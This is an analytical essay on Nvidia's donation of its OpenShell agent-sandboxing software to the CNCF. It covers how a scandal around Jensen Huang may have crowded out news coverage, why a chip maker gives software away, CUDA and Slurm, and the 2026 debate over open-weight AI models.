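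These pressures are weaker in the trade press. Journalists who cover Kubernetes aren't normally assigned to boardroom crises, and those in Salt Lake City had come to write about software. The announcement was most likely to lose coverage at business newspapers and general technology sites, where the same few people cover everything Nvidia does.

Economists have measured this kind of displacement in coverage of natural disasters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002 to test whether news coverage affected the American government's decision to send aid. Severe disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so the economists needed something that changed the coverage without changing how badly people needed help.

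Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news to test whether coverage of a disaster affects how much aid it receives. The Olympic Games, for example, take up a lot of airtime but don't affect how deadly an earthquake elsewhere is. The researchers also measured how much time the television news gave to its top three stories each day, as a sign of how little room remained for others. If disasters on busy news days received less aid, the likely reason was that fewer people had heard about them.

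A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. A disaster on the days with the most competing news needed about six times as many as one on the days with the least.

*Driven to Distraction* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2009) studied companies' quarterly profit reports, which are closer to a software announcement. It compared days when many companies reported with days when few did. On crowded days, a company's share price reacted less to surprising results at first and then moved more over the following weeks, as investors partly caught up on the news they had missed.

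Both studies make it plausible that the Huang story reduced coverage of OpenShell. But they compared thousands of cases, and there was only one OpenShell donation, so the size of the effect on disaster relief can't be applied to it. Competing news matters most to a story that an editor might or might not run. The scandal wouldn't have changed whether a newspaper that never reports on the CNCF, or a site that covers every KubeCon, wrote about OpenShell. It could have done so only at outlets in between, and there may not be many of them.

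The consequences differ even more, because a government that hears about a flood too late can't save the people who have drowned, while an engineer who misses the OpenShell news in November can still install it in January, when it may work better. The engineer's delay resembles the delayed reaction of investors, although investors have a strong financial reason to catch up and journalists seldom return to an old announcement.

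### How engineers find software

The CNCF can reach many of OpenShell's likely users directly. It named OpenShell in the summary of its main KubeCon announcement and gave Nvidia a video keynote at the conference. A copy of its guide to running OpenShell on Kubernetes is dated 4 November, almost a week before the donation, and the CNCF published the guide again on 11 November. On 1 December, long after the news sites had moved on to other stories, it published another article, *Building secure AI agent infrastructure with OpenShell* (2026).

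Companies can also learn about OpenShell from their suppliers. *Why Red Hat is building secure agent onboarding* (Ben Brahim, 2026) shows that Red Hat was already presenting OpenShell to its customers in September. Noma Security connected one of its products to OpenShell in October, according to Agent Security Index. A bank that runs its software on Red Hat's platform may therefore hear about OpenShell from a salesperson or find it in a new release, even if its engineers never read about the donation in a newspaper.

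News coverage matters more for people outside this circle. A head of security who doesn't follow Kubernetes might read about OpenShell in a business newspaper and ask the engineers to try it. Independent researchers might look for flaws in it, which would be especially valuable for new security software. If the scandal did any harm by reducing coverage, it was probably to people who wouldn't hear about the project from a supplier or at a conference.

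The scandal could also have harmed OpenShell regardless of how much coverage the donation received. A government contractor might hesitate to adopt security software from a company whose chief executive was at the centre of a suspected spying case. The open code and the transfer to a foundation should reduce that worry, but the Nvidia name may still deter some buyers. More articles about the donation would not necessarily have reassured them, and might have reminded them of the connection.

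### Uptake since 10 November

Lost coverage would do lasting harm only if it led fewer people to use or improve OpenShell. Useful measures would include the numbers of new outside contributors, organisations with maintainers, and companies running OpenShell in production. Neither Nvidia nor the CNCF appears to have published such figures since the donation. The CNCF's article of 1 December suggests that the foundation is still promoting the project, but it is not evidence of adoption.

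Releases after the donation can be compared with the last two that Agent Security Index lists, which came out in the two weeks before it. One added a way to suspend and resume sandboxes, and the other let agents send records of their activity to a company's own monitoring system. A long gap after these two would be a bad sign, but steady releases wouldn't prove much about publicity, because Nvidia's engineers could keep them going without outside help.

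Even reliable figures would be difficult to interpret, because several things happened to OpenShell at once. The move to a foundation should attract contributors, and so should KubeCon and Red Hat's work on its own version, but the scandal may have put some off. If OpenShell had 20 new outside contributors in October and 30 in December, those numbers wouldn't show whether December's total would have been 40 without the scandal.

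Agent Substrate and gVisor would make the comparison more informative. They joined the CNCF at about the same time, serve similar users and have no connection with Huang's private life. If OpenShell gains outside contributors and maintainers about as fast as they do over the next six months, the scandal probably did it little harm. If it falls well behind, the scandal is one possible explanation, along with Nvidia's control over the project and any faults in the software. Brock and Kelly gave their verdict three days after the donation, too early for any of these differences to have appeared.

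## Why a chip maker gives software away, and whether that outlasts Huang

Kelly presents the OpenShell donation as part of Nvidia's long-running commitment to open source. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to give software away. It makes most of its money from chips and the systems built around them, and people have more use for AI chips when the software for them is cheap.

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other. Huang has described AI as a "five-layer cake" of power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and infrastructure, so it usually gains when models and applications get cheaper.

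### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an insurance company uses AI to read claims. For each batch, it pays $1 to use Nvidia's chips and $1 to use another company's AI model. At $2 a batch, it finds 1,000 batches a month worth reading. Then Nvidia releases an equally good model for free, which lowers the cost to $1 a batch, and the insurer has 2,500 batches read a month.

| Per month (all figures invented) | Model costs $1 a batch | Model is free |
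|---|---|---|
| Price of a batch | $2 | $1 |
| Batches | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Spending on chips | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Spending on the model | $1,000 | $0 |

If Nvidia spends 40 cents for every dollar of chips it sells, its monthly profit rises from $600 to $1,500, minus what it spent developing the model. The company that used to sell the model loses $1,000 of income.

If Nvidia had been selling the model itself, its profit before the change would have been $1,600 a month ($600 from chips plus $1,000 from the model), and giving the model away would have reduced that by $100. A chip maker therefore has the best reason to give away the kind of software that other companies sell. AI models are a good example, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them for income and Nvidia doesn't.

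The argument also depends on demand growing. If the insurer only had 1,000 batches to read, a free model would save it money, but Nvidia wouldn't sell any more chips. Bill Wong, a research fellow at Info-Tech Research Group, skips this step in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending*. Wong says that Nvidia removes the cost of software and that customers then "have more money for hardware", but they could spend the savings on something else.

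### Does the argument fit Nvidia?

In August Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model that anyone can download, modify and use for free. Huang evidently thinks free AI will increase demand for chips, a view that the headline of International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) attributes to him.

Nvidia's market share makes the bet safer. The Daily Upside cites estimates that Nvidia has 90% of the market for chips that train AI models. Its share of inference, or running the models, had risen from 66% to 74% in a year. A chip maker with 5% of the market would mostly help its competitors by giving away a model that ran on anyone's chips, but Nvidia can expect to collect most of the extra spending on chips.

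The Daily Upside also cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that world spending on inference would reach $23.3 billion in 2026, exceeding spending on training for the first time. The $23.3 billion must cover only a narrow part of the market, because Nvidia alone reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*.

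Open models may also change who buys the chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and the makers of closed models can use their income to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) points out that a hospital or a regional cloud company that downloads an open model has no such chips. It could still buy from AMD, but it is a more dependable customer for Nvidia than Google is.

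But Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to oppose closed models. In January Huang said that open models generated one in four tokens, the words and pieces of words that AI models produce. If he was right, closed models generated the other three quarters, much of it on Nvidia's chips. Huang told Axios that open models introduce more people to AI, and that many of them will later pay for a closed service because it is more convenient and reliable. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are Nvidia's customers, so he had good reason to reassure them.

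Some of Nvidia's free software could reduce the need for chips. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning runs on a single graphics processor. NeMo Switchyard, released with it, sends each of an agent's tasks to the most suitable model, so that big models aren't used for small jobs. The Daily Upside's claim that matching models to tasks "only increases compute demand" is too strong. If Switchyard halved the chip time an insurer needed to read each batch of claims, the insurer would have to read more than twice as many batches before Nvidia sold more chips. Demand for computing has often outgrown such savings, but nothing guarantees that it will this time.

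OpenShell fits the theory less directly than a model does, because it restricts agents using ordinary processors and doesn't need a graphics chip. But an agent may call its model hundreds of times during one task, and a bank that is afraid to give agents access to its files won't pay for any of those calls. OpenShell could remove one reason not to buy chips. Nvidia also gave up very little, since it was earning little or nothing from OpenShell.

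### What Nvidia keeps closed

| Software | What it is for | How open it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Restricting AI agents | Open source, given to the CNCF |
| Nemotron | AI models for general use | Anyone can download and modify the models |
| Alpamayo | Models and simulation tools for self-driving cars | Nvidia publishes the models and the simulator |
| CUDA | Programming Nvidia's graphics chips | Free to use, but important parts are closed |

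Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could use a graphics chip for weather forecasts or AI as well as for games. Nvidia doesn't charge for CUDA, but it doesn't publish the source code of the main mathematical libraries or of parts of the compiler, which turns a programmer's text into instructions for the chip. The licence also forbids users to take apart programs they have built with CUDA in order to translate them for other companies' chips. Nvidia has opened some related code, including the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel.

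CUDA shows that software can be free without being open. The economics of complements explains why Nvidia charges nothing for CUDA, since customers need it to use the chips, but it gives Nvidia no reason to publish the code. If AMD could copy all of CUDA, the insurer could move its claims to AMD's chips much more easily.

Lockwood's *Jensen Huang* quotes Huang as saying on a podcast that CUDA at first added so much to the cost of a consumer graphics card that it "completely consumed" Nvidia's gross profit. He accepted this because developers write for the platform that most people already own. Once millions of students and researchers had a card that could run CUDA, developers had a reason to write programs for it, and those programs sold more cards. He still regards the chips' programmability and the depth of this ecosystem as Nvidia's real protection against competitors, according to a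 different interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*.

Nvidia tends to open the software that brings people to AI and to keep closed the software that makes Nvidia hard to leave. This is ordinary business sense, and it doesn't make OpenShell less useful, but it is a reason to be sceptical when Nvidia presents openness as a general principle.

### The purchase of SchedMD

Critics go further and argue that Nvidia uses open software to extend its dominance. The best test of this claim is SchedMD, a small company Nvidia bought in December 2025. SchedMD is the main developer of Slurm, an open-source program that queues jobs on a supercomputer and decides which machines run them. Universities, weather services and AI companies use Slurm, and many of them have chips from Nvidia's competitors.

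As with OpenShell, Nvidia could favour its own chips by reviewing a competitor's changes to Slurm slowly. If Nvidia and AMD each released a new chip in March, Slurm might support Nvidia's on the first day and AMD's only in September. Anyone choosing a chip that spring would have a reason to choose Nvidia's.

When Nvidia announced that it was buying SchedMD, it said it would go on developing and distributing Slurm as open-source, vendor-neutral software. It has some reason to keep this promise, because many of its customers run clusters with several makers' chips. Slurm's licence, the GNU General Public License, also protects users more than OpenShell's does, because anyone who distributes a changed version has to offer its source code under the same terms. Unhappy users could fork Slurm, but SchedMD employs many of the people who know the code best.

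Outsiders can check Nvidia's promise only by watching how long AMD's and Intel's changes to Slurm have to wait. Transferring Slurm to a foundation would be a better guarantee, and Nvidia did that with OpenShell eleven months after buying SchedMD. Donating OpenShell while keeping Slurm makes commercial sense, though it looks inconsistent if the aim is openness. OpenShell was new and needed other companies to adopt it, whereas much of the world's supercomputing already depended on Slurm.

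### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia's most public campaign for openness in 2026 was about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a debate began in Washington over restricting Chinese models. Huang opposed a ban. He called open models like Kimi "excellent" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*).

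On 24 July Huang published his first post on X, with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* gives the full text. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They also say that customers can keep their data to themselves and change suppliers, and that competition between many models lowers prices. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help researchers get computing power.

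The letter also defends distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had already accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model. The signatories want targeted laws against unlawful copying, but no sweeping limits on the technique.

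The twenty-five original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face, as well as several investors. The Linux Foundation also signed, less than four months before Nvidia gave OpenShell to the foundation's subsidiary, the CNCF. The foundation's praise for Nvidia in November therefore came from an ally, though this doesn't suggest a bargain, since it has always promoted open software.

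Nvidia published a second statement on 27 July, the day Kimi K3 became available for download. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies supported it, including Salesforce, which was not on the original list. The statement warned that blanket restrictions would weaken defences against cyberattacks and leave everyone dependent on "a few closed providers".

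Commercial interest is only a rough guide to who signed the first letter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not among the original signatories. The absence of Google and Amazon is consistent with the idea that companies with their own chips have less to gain from open models, but Microsoft also designs chips and signed. AMD, which would probably gain from open models, is not on the original list.

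### The case against unrestricted release

OpenAI and Anthropic had told Washington that Chinese companies were siphoning capabilities from their models, and that China's open models threatened America's lead in AI. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a report that the two American companies were lobbying for tighter controls. OpenAI doesn't oppose all open models, since it publishes some itself.

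The security argument is that developers have less control over misuse once they release a model's weights. If a company runs a model on its own computers and finds criminals using it to write malicious software, it can close their accounts and improve its filters for everyone the same afternoon. The company can do neither if the criminals have downloaded the model, and they can also retrain it to remove its refusals. The signatories of the July letter concede much of this, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

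The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access, because a developer could supply a dangerous model to hospitals, banks and security researchers under contract. The signatories could reply that a list of approved users would leave out small companies and most of the world, and would give a lot of power to whoever kept it.

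The letter also compares open models with open-source software, which has become safer because many people examine its code. The comparison only partly works, because a programmer can find and fix a mistake by reading OpenShell's code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Researchers have to test the model and infer what it might do, although having the weights lets them test more thoroughly. Donating OpenShell raises few of these worries. An attacker who studies its code might find a flaw, but the code itself gives the attacker no dangerous new ability.

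Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Huang told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". He named nobody, but Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that critics suspect the safety campaigns of Anthropic and OpenAI could protect their market position. The same suspicion applies to Nvidia, which would sell more chips if its position prevailed. Both suspicions may be correct, but we can't tell from them whether a particular model is safe to release.

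Huang had some success in Washington. After meeting him on 28 July, the Democratic senator Mark Warner called Huang's argument compelling and doubted that open models were "a genie we can put back in the bottle".

### How much of this depended on Huang

Kelly quotes Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who spoke before Huang's return, as calling the donation a "last action" in support of open source. Her phrase implies that Huang had a larger part in the donation than anyone has shown. Barkley announced it, and if the CNCF took about as long to approve OpenShell as it took to approve gVisor, Nvidia had applied before 29 October, when the first report about a spy appeared.

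Huang's personal contribution is easier to see in the campaign for open models. He posted the letter, gave the interviews and went to see the senators. Another chief executive could have signed the letter, but probably wouldn't have had his access to the president and Congress.

Huang took up the subject again after his return, in his opening statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 1 December. CBS News published the statement that morning in *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (Ahmed, 2026), published by *Tom's Hardware* on 2 December, connects the statement in its headline with "securing a future for open-weight AI and keeping CUDA relevant". The Intelligence Committee was originally to take part,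 but its chairman withdrew for lack of time, according to *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today* (Alois, 2026).

Huang told the House that researchers can use open models to study AI safety, start-ups can build businesses on them, and established companies can use them to reinvent themselves. He had said all this in July, but according to EconoTimes he now added conditions, saying that Americans should be free to use open and closed models once the models have been rigorously evaluated, and that the models should have suitable safety protections and comply with American law and national security requirements.

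In July the signatories presented evaluation mainly as a benefit of openness, because many researchers can test a model that they can download. In December Huang treated it as something that should happen before people use the model. This change matters because a government could accept his new wording and still keep Kimi K3 out of the country by ruling that it had failed the evaluation. He may have meant less than that, since he didn't say who should evaluate the models or what would count as passing.

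Two days later, in his statement to the Senate, Huang listed open models third among his principles for American AI. The first two were that the world's AI should be built on American technology and that America should have first access to the best chips. He called open models important to "America's freedom to innovate" but left out the detailed conditions. He added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

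The scandal may have damaged this campaign more than it damaged OpenShell. Lichtenberg had already written in July that Huang's praise for Chinese models put him closer to Beijing's position than to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The spying suspicions give opponents an easy way to dismiss Huang as an advocate for open models, though they have no bearing on whether open models are a good idea. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) opens with the facts about Megaspeed that he could not recall, such as how many chips Nvidia had sold to it.

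### Nvidia under Kress

Colette Kress remains Nvidia's chief financial officer, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). She was interim chief executive for eleven days, which was too short to show whether she would have continued Huang's open-source policy. Companies don't usually redesign their software strategy while looking for a new chief executive.

Her public comments since his return concern money. EconoTimes reports that she reaffirmed a forecast of 75% revenue growth for Nvidia's 2028 financial year and said customers still want more AI infrastructure than suppliers can provide. This weakens the short-term case for free software. If Nvidia already sells every chip it can get made, the insurer's extra 1,500 batches lengthen the queue or raise the price without increasing the number of chips sold. The benefit comes later, when supply has caught up and customers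 can choose between Nvidia and AMD.

A successor who wanted to save money could therefore cut the budget for Nemotron or OpenShell and see no effect on sales for a year or two. Huang seems unlikely to do that, because he let CUDA consume the company's gross profit in the expectation of later returns. His permanent departure might matter most here, since the commercial reasons for openness would remain but a new chief executive would need the patience to act on them.

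Even a hostile successor couldn't recall OpenShell's published code or the Nemotron models people have already downloaded. But Nvidia could stop paying its engineers to work on OpenShell, and it could release the next Nemotron, or later versions of NVKE and NVKR, under a stricter licence or keep them closed.
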